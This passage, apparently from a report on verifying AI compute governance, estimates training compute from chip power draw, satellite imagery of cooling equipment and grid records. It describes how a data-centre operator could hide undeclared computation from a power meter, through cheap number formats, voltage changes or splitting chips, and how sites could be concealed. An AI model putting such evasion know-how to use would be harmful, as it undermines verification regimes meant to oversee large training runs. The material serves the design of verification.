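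A large site could also finish the run quickly. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 has the 8-bit computing capacity of 1.1 million H100s. If the whole site ran at a third of its peak speed, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 38 hours and 10^25 in under four. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could do over 20 runs of that size a month, and expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 a month by the end of 2027.

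The smallest of the 96 sites that Epoch AI covers have less than 50 MW. A site of that size could still complete a threshold run in 90 days with H100s, and much sooner with GB300s. Epoch AI says it has more trouble finding data centres below 100 MW.

### From watts back to operations

Newkirk and colleagues predicted servers' power draw from their workloads. Their model, which uses the number of operations per server, was off by 11.4 per cent on average, while estimates from the rated power were off by 27 to 37 per cent. But the researchers knew what the servers were running. A verifier who knows only that some GB300s drew 16.5 MW for 90 days can't tell whether they did 10^26 FLOP of DeepSeek-V3 training or 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP of 4-bit Llama training.

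Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, take the harder case of an operator who is trying to deceive the verifier. They ask how much undeclared work could have run without making the meter reading suspicious. Their model is

P = rF + P_0,

where F is the number of operations a second, r the energy per operation, and P_0 the overhead that doesn't depend on the computation, such as leakage current and idle circuits. The verifier reads only P. The operator influences all three terms on the right, and can produce the same power with a few expensive operations or many cheap ones.

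To see why r varies, start with the power that a chip uses for switching its circuits, αCV²f. Here C is the capacitance of the circuits (how much charge they store per volt), α the fraction of it that switches in each clock cycle, V the voltage and f the number of cycles a second. If the chip completes N operations per cycle, then F = Nf, and dividing the power by F gives

r = αCV²/N.

The clock frequency cancels out. It still matters indirectly, because a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage.

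Kimpson and colleagues measured r by multiplying large matrices on an A100, an older NVIDIA chip. The sizes of the matrices determine the number of operations, so the researchers could divide the energy used by that number. They tested 60 combinations of five number formats, six kinds of input values and two ways of storing the data.

Number format had by far the largest effect on energy per operation, which typically differed by a factor of 13.5 between the most and least energy-intensive formats. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes more circuitry than multiplying two 8-bit numbers, and the chip can do more of the 8-bit multiplications in each cycle.

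The values being multiplied affect power draw because a circuit uses energy when its bits flip. If every input is zero, no input bits flip. Kimpson and colleagues created the opposite case with a checkerboard of the patterns 0101... and 1010..., which flips every input bit at each step. Across the six kinds of values, this factor was 1.88.

The energy a chip uses can also depend on where it keeps its data. In *TokenJoule* (2026), a model of the energy used by AI chips, a 16-bit matrix operation on an A100 uses 0.70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching one byte from the main memory uses 105 picojoules, as much as 150 operations. Large matrix multiplications use each number many times after fetching it, which is why Kimpson and colleagues found a difference of only 4 per cent. They expect a larger difference for work that depends more on memory.

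The value of r grows with the square of the voltage. A modern chip's supply is about 1 volt and can move by roughly 10 per cent either way, so r can vary by a factor of about (1.1/0.9)², or 1.5. Kimpson and colleagues based this on the physics of such chips because the computing service they used did not let them control the clock. A data centre operator can control it, and NVIDIA offers two standard settings, MaxP for the highest power and MaxQ for the most work per watt.

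The energy per operation, r, ranged from 0.79 picojoules for 8-bit zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit numbers with many flipping bits. A verifier with only a power meter could therefore misestimate the number of operations by a factor of 25, even before accounting for voltage. If the verifier can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to 1.10–2.19 picojoules.

### The limit on hidden work

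Kimpson and colleagues assume that the meter is perfect and that some other method has confirmed that the C_d declared operations ran in the declared format. The verifier then only needs to check whether the same machine also did undeclared work.

An honest operator's energy could be as high as r_hi C_d + E_hi, with the most expensive declared operations and the highest overhead. The verifier can't raise an alarm below this level without sometimes accusing honest operators. A cheat runs the declared work as cheaply as possible, keeps the overhead low, and spends the difference on C_h hidden operations at a cost of r_h each. The total passes if

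r_lo C_d + r_h C_h + E_lo ≤ r_hi C_d + E_hi,

which means

C_h ≤ [(r_hi − r_lo) C_d + E_hi − E_lo] / r_h.

It is convenient to divide both sides by C_max, the number of operations the machine could do at peak speed in the declared format over the whole period. If h is the declared work as a share of C_max, the energy limit becomes

C_h / C_max ≤ sh + b,

with s = (r_hi − r_lo) / r_h and b = (E_hi − E_lo) / (r_h C_max). The slope s reflects how uncertain the cost of declared work is, and b how uncertain the overhead is. The limit rises with h, so an operator with more declared work can hide more behind it.

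But the hidden work also needs time on the machine. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, even at peak speed, and leaves at most 1 − h. If the hidden work uses a format that runs γ times as fast as the declared one, then

C_h / C_max ≤ γ(1 − h).

Both limits apply at once, so the most that the operator can hide, which Kimpson and colleagues call β, is the smaller of the two:

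β = min[sh + b, γ(1 − h)].

The energy limit rises with h and the capacity limit falls, so β is largest where they meet:

h* = (γ − b) / (s + γ), β* = γ(s + b) / (s + γ).

### The A100 result

In the formula, the energy per operation for declared 16-bit work ranges from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. To estimate the overhead, Kimpson and colleagues measured the chip's idle power in several states. The chip drew from 62.9 W when cold to 96.2 W just after heavy work. Allowing for a 5 per cent sensor tolerance widens the gap to 41.2 W.

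A separate experiment measured the energy used by hidden work. In each 10-second period, the chip did the same burst of declared work, then a varying amount of hidden work, then idled for the rest of the period. The slope of energy against hidden operations gives the energy used by one more operation. This is lower than the total energy divided by the total operations, because the chip would have drawn its idle power anyway. Kimpson and colleagues found a lower limit of 0.51 picojoules per operation using 8-bit zeros, the case that takes the least energy.

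So s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 = 2.14. The A100's published peak for 16-bit work is 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second, which gives b = 41.2 / (0.51 × 10^−12 × 3.12 × 10^14) = 0.26. Its 8-bit peak is twice as high, so γ = 2. The limits meet at

h* = (2 − 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) = 0.42,

β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) = 1.16.

In this worst case, the operator declares work that uses 42 per cent of the machine's capacity and spends the other 58 per cent on hidden 8-bit operations, which run twice as fast as the declared format. The verifier therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared format.

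That number overstates how much useful computation a cheat could hide. Multiplying zeros computes nothing useful. The formula also uses published peak speeds, and with the speeds Kimpson and colleagues reached, the result is 0.91. If the hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers, which they consider highly likely for training a frontier model, the result falls to 0.66.

Declared work at 90 per cent of capacity would help the verifier, since it leaves room for at most 0.2, but real training seldom comes close to that level. The 21 per cent in *EngGPT2* and the roughly 50 per cent that Baker and colleagues regard as common lie on either side of the worst case at 42 per cent. A chip that reaches 42 per cent of its peak isn't necessarily free for the other 58 per cent of the time, because it may be waiting for data in gaps too short or irregular for another job to use.

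### A cheat that passed the energy test

The formula assumes that a cheater can combine the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work, which may be impossible on a real chip. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a real case, using two 10-second runs on another A100. In the honest run, the chip did a set number of 16-bit multiplications with values that take more energy to multiply, then sat idle. In the cheating run, it did the same number with values that take less energy and filled the remaining time with hidden 8-bit work, adjusted so that both runs used about the same energy. The cheating run passed if its energy stayed below the honest average plus three standard deviations.

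When declared work took up 10 per cent of the machine's capacity, honest runs used an average of 1,291 joules and cheating runs used 1,279, although the cheating runs also did hidden work equal to 19 per cent of capacity. When declared work took up 21.6 per cent, hidden work reached 41 per cent, nearly twice the declared amount. This was close to the most that could be hidden without triggering the alarm, since the highest reading among the cheating runs came within 0.9 per cent of the alarm level.

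For the same amount of declared work, the formula gives 0.72. The true maximum for the A100 should therefore lie between 0.41, which is already a poor result for a verifier with a perfect meter, and 1.16. It depends on how much work the operator declares and how well it arranges the rest.

Both numbers depend on how freely the operator can choose the values in the declared work. An operator who really trains a language model on text can't fill its matrices with zeros, and must multiply whatever numbers the training produces. But the verifier doesn't know how much energy it takes to multiply them.

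### Narrowing the limit

The verifier can remove that uncertainty by repeating a sample of the declared work on its own chips and measuring the energy. Kimpson and colleagues calculate how far this and other restrictions would lower the limit. Each row of the table includes the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β* |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 |
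| The energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it at the same clock setting | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as two measured language-model layers | 0.071 |
| The chip was never in its cold, idle state | 0.059 |

Repeating the work would remove all doubt about r if the two sets of chips were identical. Three other A100s agreed with the first to within 2 to 3 per cent, and Kimpson and colleagues allow a difference of 0.05 picojoules, which gives a limit of 0.34. The limit rises to 0.54 with the 0.2 picojoules they suggest for chips from different manufacturers. The clock is a bigger obstacle, because an operator who can secretly change it also changes the voltage. Repeating the work then helps very little, and the limit stays at about 1. No verifier can yet check the clock reliably, though Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up its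 frequency.

The largest improvement after that comes from basing the estimate of hidden work on a real model's operations rather than on multiplying zeros. Kimpson and colleagues took one layer of a trained language model, Pythia-6.9B, converted it mostly to 8-bit numbers and ran it on real text in two configurations. Each additional operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, five times as much as multiplying zeros, so the same spare energy could power only a fifth as many operations. It is doubtful that a determined cheat would need that much energy per operation, because a better-written program might do useful work with less. Kimpson and colleagues do not present 2.53 picojoules as a minimum for useful computation.

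In the last row, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from overhead. A direct and trustworthy reading of P_0 would halve the limit again, to 0.030.

Even a fraction of 0.059 can be a lot of computation at a large site. Over 90 days, 100,000 H100s have a peak capacity of about 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If the A100 fractions applied to them, a hidden run could reach 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP under the most favourable limit, 0.059, which is well above the European threshold of 10^25. At 0.41, it could reach 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The 0.059 limit would exclude a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP only at a site with no more than about 22,000 H100s.

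### From one chip to a data centre

Nobody has tested whether the fractions carry over like this. All the measurements come from A100s in one cluster. Newer chips support more number formats, including 4-bit ones, and have different power controls, so both r and γ will differ. The voltage stayed almost constant during the experiments that set the range for declared work. An operator who lowered it could make declared and hidden operations use less energy than any that Kimpson and colleagues measured, so the limit for an A100 might be higher than 1.16.

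They also read the energy from a counter on the chip. The verifier's meter on the power cable would also measure losses in the power supply and perhaps the cooling, which makes the overhead less certain. For example, at a site with 1,000 MW of computing equipment, not knowing whether the PUE is 1.15 or 1.20 leaves 50 MW unexplained, enough for three of the GB300 threshold runs. A meter that covers only the computing equipment would avoid that problem.

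A cheating operator also has more options with a data centre than with a single chip. The operator could pack the declared work onto some chips and leave others free for a hidden run, instead of fitting the hidden run into gaps in the declared work. Kimpson and colleagues have no formula for many chips that share power and cooling, and regard this as an open problem.

Some of the untested factors could help the verifier. The calculation uses only the total energy, which in effect assumes that the operator can change power instantly and at will. Real chips and power supplies limit how fast the load can change, so a verifier who accounted for those limits could probably rule out some of the cheating schedules. A detailed record of power over time might also reveal the rhythm of training, which would help identify the type of work even when its amount remains uncertain.

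## Heat and cooling equipment seen from above

A verifier who cannot install a meter at a data centre can still look for its heat in satellite images. Thermal images show warm surfaces directly. Ordinary images show the chillers and fans, from which analysts estimate how much heat the site can remove. So far, counting this equipment has given more useful numbers than thermal imaging.

### From the chip to the open air

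In a modern AI server, liquid coolant flows through a metal plate on top of each chip. The coolant passes its heat to a loop of water, which carries the heat out of the hall. Many older servers blow air over the chips instead, and coils in the hall transfer the heat from the air to the water.

Most data centres use one of two kinds of outdoor cooling equipment. An air-cooled chiller is a large refrigeration machine with fans that blow outside air across hot metal coils. In a cooling tower, warm water trickles down through a stream of air, and the part that evaporates carries heat away.

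To remove 50 MW of heat by warming outside air by 10°C, fans have to move about 5 tonnes of air a second. A cooling tower that removed the same heat entirely by evaporation would evaporate about 20 kilograms of water a second, or 1,800 tonnes a day.

A thermal satellite can hardly measure the warm air rising from a chiller. Its camera has to use infrared wavelengths that pass through the atmosphere, and air emits little at wavelengths it hardly absorbs. The camera therefore records the metal around the fans instead. Once vapour from a cooling tower condenses into droplets, even an ordinary camera can photograph the plume.

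### Surface temperature is not power

Every surface radiates according to its temperature:

M = εσT^4,

where M is the power radiated per square metre, T the temperature in kelvin and σ a constant, 5.67 × 10^−8. The emissivity ε says how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter, for which it is 1. A perfect emitter at 295 K (22 °C) gives off 429 watts per square metre, and at 305 K it gives off 491. The warmer surface therefore radiates about 61 watts more from each square metre, or 0.6 MW from a hectare.

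If a 50 MW site has a hectare of equipment that much warmer than its surroundings, the extra radiation carries away just over 1 per cent of the site's heat. Nearly all the rest leaves in the moving air or vapour. A verifier who measured the radiation perfectly would still have to infer the other 99 per cent of the power from it.

Estimating heat output from surface temperature requires accounting for wind and fan speed. Moving air might remove 10 watts per square metre for each kelvin of difference between the surface and the air in a light breeze, and 30 in a strong wind. At the same surface and air temperatures, a chiller casing could therefore lose three times as much heat in the strong wind. Faster fans can also make a chiller's surfaces cooler while it removes more heat.

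The roof of the hall is not much help either. If the air under an insulated roof is 15 K warmer than the air outside, and the roof transmits 0.25 watts per square metre per kelvin, less than 4 watts per square metre escapes. That warms the outer surface by only a few tenths of a degree.

The sensor doesn't measure temperature directly. It measures radiation in a band of wavelengths, which in simplified form is

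L = τ[εB(T) + (1 − ε)L_sky] + L_air.

Here B(T) is the radiation a perfect emitter would give off in that band, L_sky is the radiation falling on the surface from above, τ is the fraction of radiation that gets through the atmosphere, and L_air is the radiation the air adds on the way. An analyst has to estimate every other term to calculate T. Bare, shiny metal has a low emissivity and mostly reflects the cold sky, so a hot metal duct can look colder than the gravel next to it.

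Radiation in the mid-wave infrared, at around 4 micrometres, changes more with temperature than radiation at longer wavelengths. When a surface warms from 300 to 310 K, its radiation rises by almost half at 4 micrometres, compared with about a sixth at 10 micrometres. The same telescope also produces a sharper image at the shorter wavelength, but by day some of the mid-wave radiation is reflected sunlight.

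Thermal images also can't show the once-a-second power swings of training. Suppose the cooling loop of a 50 MW site holds 200 tonnes of water. If the chips draw an extra 20 MW for half a second, the water warms by about a hundredth of a degree, and the pipes and chillers even out most of that change before the heat reaches the outside.

### Large pixels and small ones

Landsat, the American series of Earth observation satellites, records thermal images with pixels 100 metres across. SatVu, a British company, sells thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels, about 800 of which would fit into one Landsat pixel.

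A pixel holds roughly the average of everything inside it. If a warm object fills a fraction f of the pixel and is ΔT warmer than the rest, the pixel as a whole appears warmer by

ΔT_pixel ≈ f ΔT.

A row of chillers 60 metres long and 10 metres wide, with surfaces 15 K warmer than the ground, fills 6 per cent of a 100-metre pixel and raises its temperature reading by 0.9 K. A car park and the field beside it can easily differ by more than that. At a resolution of 3.5 metres, the same row covers about 49 pixels, and those in the middle show the full 15 K difference.

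SatVu's chief executive told The National (2026) that its cameras were 30 times more powerful than those of Landsat and Europe's Copernicus programme: "We can see a vehicle, they can see a building." The figure is about right for Landsat as a ratio of pixel widths. The gap is larger for Copernicus, because the thermal pixels of its Sentinel-3 satellites are about a kilometre wide. But the coarser sensors cover far more ground. SatVu gives its scene size as 16 square kilometres in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), so covering a country the size of China once would take 600,000 scenes. A verifier would have to know roughly where to look before ordering a SatVu image.

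### Sun, cloud and the next pass

Midday sun delivers up to 1,000 watts per square metre, or 10 MW per hectare, far more than the 0.6 MW in the example above. The European Space Agency's *Europe feels the heat beneath our feet* (2026) reports that on a late morning during a heatwave, the agency's Sentinel-3 measured ground temperatures of 48 °C in Madrid and up to 55 °C in parts of central Spain. Rock, sand and asphalt were considerably hotter than the air. On such a day a car park can be as warm as a working chiller, so night images are usually better for finding man-made heat.

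HotSat-2, the SatVu satellite now in regular service, can take them. The World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* register lists it in an orbit 512 kilometres up that crosses the equator at noon local time. A satellite in such an orbit also crosses on the other side of the Earth at midnight local time, so half of its passes come near the worst time of day for this purpose and half at a good one.

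Cloud blocks thermal infrared day and night. The heatwave image has blank white areas where the satellite could measure only cloud. SatVu advertises monitoring "regardless of weather", which can't be true of a thermal camera when cloud covers the site.

The gaps between satellite passes also matter. The two working Landsat satellites together cover most places every eight days, which gives 11 passes in a 90-day training run, with perhaps half of them usable if the site is often cloudy. SatNews (2026) reports that SatVu wants at least ten satellites within two or three years, enough for up to 20 observations a day of important sites. That would be enough to follow a site through a long run, but it would not help detect a run that the largest data centres can finish in a day or two, because a big site that runs all the time looks much the same before, during and after it.

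### Which thermal satellites work now

High-resolution thermal imaging is a new commercial service, and for more than two years nobody could buy new images of this kind. SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, launched in June 2023 and, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*, worked only until that December. HotSat-2 reached orbit in March 2026 and began commercial service on 29 June. According to SatNews, it has a resolution of 3.5 metres by day and night and can record up to 60 seconds of video. The first images from HotSat-3 followed in December, according to SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026).

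Hydrosat, a competing thermal imaging company, is developing high-resolution sensors for governments' intelligence and surveillance missions (Faleti, 2026, *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs*). The sensors are not yet in service.

Other new thermal satellites serve different purposes. Greece has four small ones, launched in May 2026, for detecting wildfires. ESA's *First light from the Hellenic Fire System* (2026) shows that their first image detected the heat of greater Athens. Sentinel-3C has also returned its first maps of land and sea temperature. Such satellites can detect a burning forest or a hot city, but their images are too coarse to show which chillers are running at a data centre. Governments may have sharper thermal cameras in orbit, but they don't publish what these can do.

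### The bitcoin mine at Rockdale

The best-known thermal image of a data centre shows a bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) released it on 16 December 2025 and pointed out warm rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards. The company says this pattern distinguishes the active parts of the site from the dormant ones. SatVu didn't name the mine, but Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that Riot Platforms runs one at Rockdale that consumes 700 MW.

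Knowing which parts of a site are running helps a verifier. If an operator declared half a campus empty, warm chillers across all of it would be hard to explain. But SatVu published the image without temperatures, a power estimate or a comparison with the mine's own records, so outsiders can't judge how reliable the reading is. The image also contains nothing that would distinguish bitcoin mining from AI work.

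The company also described the image as "near-real-time". Space.com reported that it most likely dates from 2023, because HotSat-1 had failed by the end of that year and its replacement had yet to launch. If so, the image was about two years old.

SatVu's wider claims need similar caution, because the company sells the images. It tells investors that thermal images can show a data centre starting up days or weeks before the owner announces it, and that they can be used to check whether the heat matches the claimed capacity. The first claim is plausible, because a hall that goes from empty to full produces a large change in heat, and the analyst only has to compare the site with its own earlier images. The second would require converting surface temperature into power, and SatVu has not published a method for that.

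SatVu's best example so far is a Cuban oil refinery. In *First light, real insight* (2026), the company says that HotSat-2 recorded activity there on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. SatVu published the image on 7 May, after the announcement, so this was not a public prediction. In the same release, SatVu says that a gas liquefaction plant in Australia was running at 50 per cent of capacity, but it gives no error range and does not explain how it arrived at the number.

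Heat also doesn't always mean that a plant is working. After a fire shut down the Al Zour refinery in Kuwait in 2023, SatVu's images showed less human activity there, but The National reports that the flare stack was still active two weeks later.

### Estimating power from the cooling equipment

Epoch AI's estimates of data centre power, such as the 1,037 MW for New Carlisle, rely heavily on visible-light photographs of cooling equipment. Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain told 404 Media in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that cooling was "a very useful clue" to power consumption. Cooling fans usually have to be outdoors, so they can be photographed even if the operator keeps its electricity contract secret.

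Epoch AI first identifies the type of cooling and counts the units. At the Stargate site in Abilene, for example, each air-cooled chiller has 24 fans. Analysts need pixels of 30 centimetres or less to count them. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products then gives the capacity of one unit from the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space. Two formulas lead from there to power:

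IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE.

IT power is the power drawn by the computing equipment. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling must also remove. Peak PUE is the ratio of total site power to IT power at the largest loads the site can carry, rather than over its average energy use. Epoch AI usually assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

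A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and from these the model calculates 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit gives the flow of water as 144,480 gallons a minute. Engineers reckon on 3 gallons a minute for each "ton" of tower capacity, which is 4,396 watts, so the permit implies

144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW.

The two agree to within 1 per cent. The cooling capacity must lie between the IT power and the total power, so 210 MW of cooling with a peak PUE of 1.2 would mean an IT power of 175 to 210 MW.

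Most estimates are less exact. Judging by product specifications, a cooling unit's true capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. In the two cases where it knew the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Where it had some other reference, such as the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference value. However, Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit the same reference data, so the errors at new sites could be larger.

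The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover standard Amazon data centres, which have no obvious fans outside, though one can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

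Having several kinds of evidence helps. For Abilene, Epoch AI compared six power estimates based on direct reports, chips and cooling. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

Even a good estimate gives only the cooling capacity, which can exceed what the chips are drawing because operators install spare units and a half-empty hall may already have all its chillers. The error is also large compared with the power draw of a single training run. At New Carlisle, Epoch AI's usual margin of a factor of 1.4 gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW, which is many times wider than the 45 MW of the threshold run on H100s.

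### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests ordinary satellite photographs on two sites. At one, a 100 MW data centre that Khazna is building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, it checks whether the photographs match the company's statements.

Satellite images at first matched Khazna's announcements. The company said on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before, with 10-metre pixels, shows the outline of the site and disturbed ground. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, workers were still covering the foundation layer with pale slabs in May and June, and the apparent metal supports were only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that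 Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had first promised to open by the third quarter of 2025 but later gave December 2026 for the initial phase.

Satellites can detect construction fairly easily because it changes a large area over many months. Photographs taken before the roof is on can also reveal something about the interior, since the foundations may show where the rows of racks will go.

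The second site is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which was already running. The photographs show cooling towers, air-cooled chillers, gas turbines and three electrical substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two substations, 8 and 150 MW. The third looked about as large as the second, which suggested another 150 MW. The utility later announced an additional 150 MW, which was consistent with that estimate. Epoch AI's cooling estimates for the site covered a much wider range, from 200 to 500 MW, which included the published figure of 300 MW.

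Colossus is also a small real example of checking compliance from above. In 2024 xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. Photographs from an aircraft in spring 2025 showed 35, local people complained, and the company began to remove the extra ones. By July it had approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Anyone could check this limit by counting large objects outdoors, but training runs can't be counted from a photograph.

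Photographs and thermal images together can show that a data centre exists, how large it is, how far construction has progressed and probably whether it is operating. They do not show what type of computation it runs. Epoch AI adds that even a perfect analysis of a site may not identify the company using it, because rental agreements are often secret. A verifier who knew that a cloud company owned a data centre would still not know how much of it, if any, an AI developer was renting.

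### The nuclear precedent

Arms-control researchers have studied a similar problem. Reactors that make plutonium for weapons give off a great deal of heat, and so do gaseous-diffusion plants, which enrich uranium by pumping it as a gas through thousands of porous barriers. In *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* (2000), Zhang and von Hippel asked whether commercial satellites could detect whether these facilities were running.

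Declassified American spy photographs showed that satellites with 1-metre pixels should be able to detect the vapour plumes of cooling towers. Earlier researchers had found that Landsat-5's thermal sensor, with 120-metre pixels, could detect the warm water that reactors discharge into lakes and rivers. Zhang and von Hippel showed that the same sensor could detect the warm roofs of large diffusion plants. They wanted to use these signs to check declarations that plants had shut down, so the analyst would already know where to look and roughly what a running plant looked like.

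*Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites* (Bernstein, 2001) examined one plant in detail, at Portsmouth, Ohio. Bernstein concluded that, for most of the year, analysts could very likely tell in clear weather that a large diffusion plant was operating.

The method is still in use. HotSat-1 images of North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex in late 2023 showed warm water flowing out and heat over two reactors, according to SatVu's *Use case*. According to Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), a Stanford project that tested HotSat-1 images concluded that a dormant North Korean reactor was now likely operational. In *Satellite Image Analysis*, Kobayashi (2026) infers from periodic steam since January 2026 that a new Chinese nuclear fuel reprocessing plant has probably begun operating.

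*Cooling tower and plume modeling for satellite remote sensing applications* (Powers, 1995) proposes estimating a power plant's output from the heat it sheds, using a model of the cooling tower and its plume. The same approach might work for a data centre with cooling towers, if the verifier also knew the weather and the airflow through the fans.

Heat is more useful to a nuclear inspector than to an AI verifier. A reactor that runs on natural uranium makes very roughly one gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, and the operator can't change that ratio much. In contrast, the energy used for an arithmetic operation varied by a factor of 25 on a single type of chip. The nuclear inspector may also need to know only whether a reactor is hot, since one that should have shut down has no innocent reason to be, while a data centre has many.

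The history of uranium enrichment also gives reason for caution. Gas centrifuges, which have replaced diffusion, need only a few per cent as much electricity for the same enrichment. 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021) calls North Korea's plutonium reactors easy to monitor by commercial satellite and its enrichment work much harder, because enrichment plants have fewer distinctive features and visible signs of operation. AI chips are also becoming more efficient, though more gradually, so a training run of fixed size gives off less heat with each generation.

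### Sites that are hard to find

Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent, up from about 15 per cent in November 2025. None of the sites in it were built to escape notice. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from public sources such as a company announcement, a news story or a permit, and then looks for it in satellite images. For example, it found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that Amazon had data centres there.

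The Federation of American Scientists doubts that ordinary satellite photographs are suitable for finding even very large data centres without such a lead, because the buildings look too much like other large sheds. Searching the photographs is also slow. According to Stanford HAI, a human analyst in 2024 could search at most about 100 square kilometres a day, while commercial satellites photographed millions. AI could do much of this searching, but it would still have to distinguish data centres from factories and warehouses without raising thousands of false alarms.

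Small sites are even harder to identify. A cluster of 5,000 H100s gives off about 7 MW of heat, which a handful of large chillers can remove, and many hospitals and factories have similar equipment on the roof. The cluster could also occupy part of an existing industrial building. Heat from a neighbouring steelworks or power station can hide the data centre's in a coarse thermal image, and a nearby substation may not supply the data centre at all. A thermal image at 3.5-metre resolution would separate the heat sources but might not show what each one is for.

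Underground halls hide the building, which is the most obvious sign. The heat still has to leave as warm air or warm water, but the verifier may have to recognise a few vents in the countryside. Cooling with lake or river water leaves few fans to count. The warm discharge may create a patch like those Landsat detected near reactors, but a small discharge into a large river soon becomes too dilute to detect.

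Zhang and von Hippel concluded in *Using Commercial Observation Satellites to Verify that Uranium Enrichment Gaseous Diffusion Plants* that, "in the absence of significant concealment efforts", satellites could show whether a large diffusion plant was running. The same condition applies to data centres, and probably more strictly. A diffusion plant was an enormous industrial complex that few countries could build, whereas an operator can divide AI chips among many ordinary buildings.

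## Electrical load seen from outside the site

A data centre that buys electricity leaves traces in its supplier's records, on the lines that serve it and in the wider grid. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed using these traces to find unauthorised data centres. They expected a site's total energy use to give a reasonable estimate of its operations, but perhaps only precise enough to catch large violations. They cited as precedent economists who had used energy consumption to question China's reported growth.

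Since then, companies have begun selling minute-by-minute power readings for individual data centres, and a utility has traced a rhythmic swing in power to one data centre. Converting power to computing operations has proved less reliable, as the A100 experiments showed.

### Connection requests and utility records

The developer of a large data centre has to ask for a grid connection, often years before any chips arrive. The request gives the site's location and maximum power draw. Once the site opens, the utility's billing meter records its energy use, typically every 15 or 30 minutes.

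The United States is about to collect more of this information. According to PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern US, federal regulators ordered the reliability body NERC in July 2026 to submit its first standards for "computational loads" by 31 December. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes draft rules that would require the owner and operator of a computing site to register if the site draws at least 50 MW at 100 kilovolts or more. The draft definition covers AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary software, so a verifier could use the register to find the big sites but not to learn what they compute.

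A site built for a single 90-day threshold run might not appear in it, since the run would average only 45 MW on H100s or 16.5 MW on GB300s. Other authorities set different thresholds for a large load. Texas uses 75 MW, according to NASPI (2026), and federal regulators generally use 20 MW, according to Ting, a company that makes electrical sensors for homes.

Obtaining any of these records requires help from the utility, its government or a spy. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) notes that the largest cloud companies rarely disclose their loads because they consider them business-sensitive.

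The requests can also mislead. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes "ghost demand", speculative applications for projects that may never exist. A government could also hide a real data centre without a new application by putting the chips in an old aluminium smelter, which already has a large connection and a history of heavy, steady use.

### Sensors beside the power line

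An observer can measure the power flowing through an overhead line without touching it. Energy Risk's *Pioneers power* traces the business to Genscape, which two energy traders founded in 1999. The company placed devices near power stations and sold the readings to other traders.

The devices pick up the alternating magnetic field of the current. For three conductors side by side, a distance d apart and each carrying a current I, the field at a much larger distance r is about

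B = √3 μ_0 I d / (2πr^2),

where μ_0 is a constant, 4π × 10^−7. The three currents peak at different moments and always add up to zero, so their fields largely cancel at a distance. The power is

P = √3 V I cos φ,

where V is the voltage between conductors and φ the lag between voltage and current. Utilities keep V nearly constant, so the current is the main thing to measure. A 100 MW data centre on a 230-kilovolt line draws about 250 amps. With conductors 6 metres apart, the field 30 metres away is about 0.6 microtesla, which a simple coil can measure if no other line is close by.

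The patent *Apparatus and method for monitoring power and current flow* describes a device placed within about 200 feet (60 metres) of a power line, preferably 60 to 100 feet away. It compares the magnetic field with the line's electric field, or with the voltage at a wall socket, to determine which way power is flowing. An observer with a sensor near every line into a site can add up the flows to get the site's net consumption. The device can run on a battery and a solar panel, and needs no connection to the utility's equipment or space on its land.

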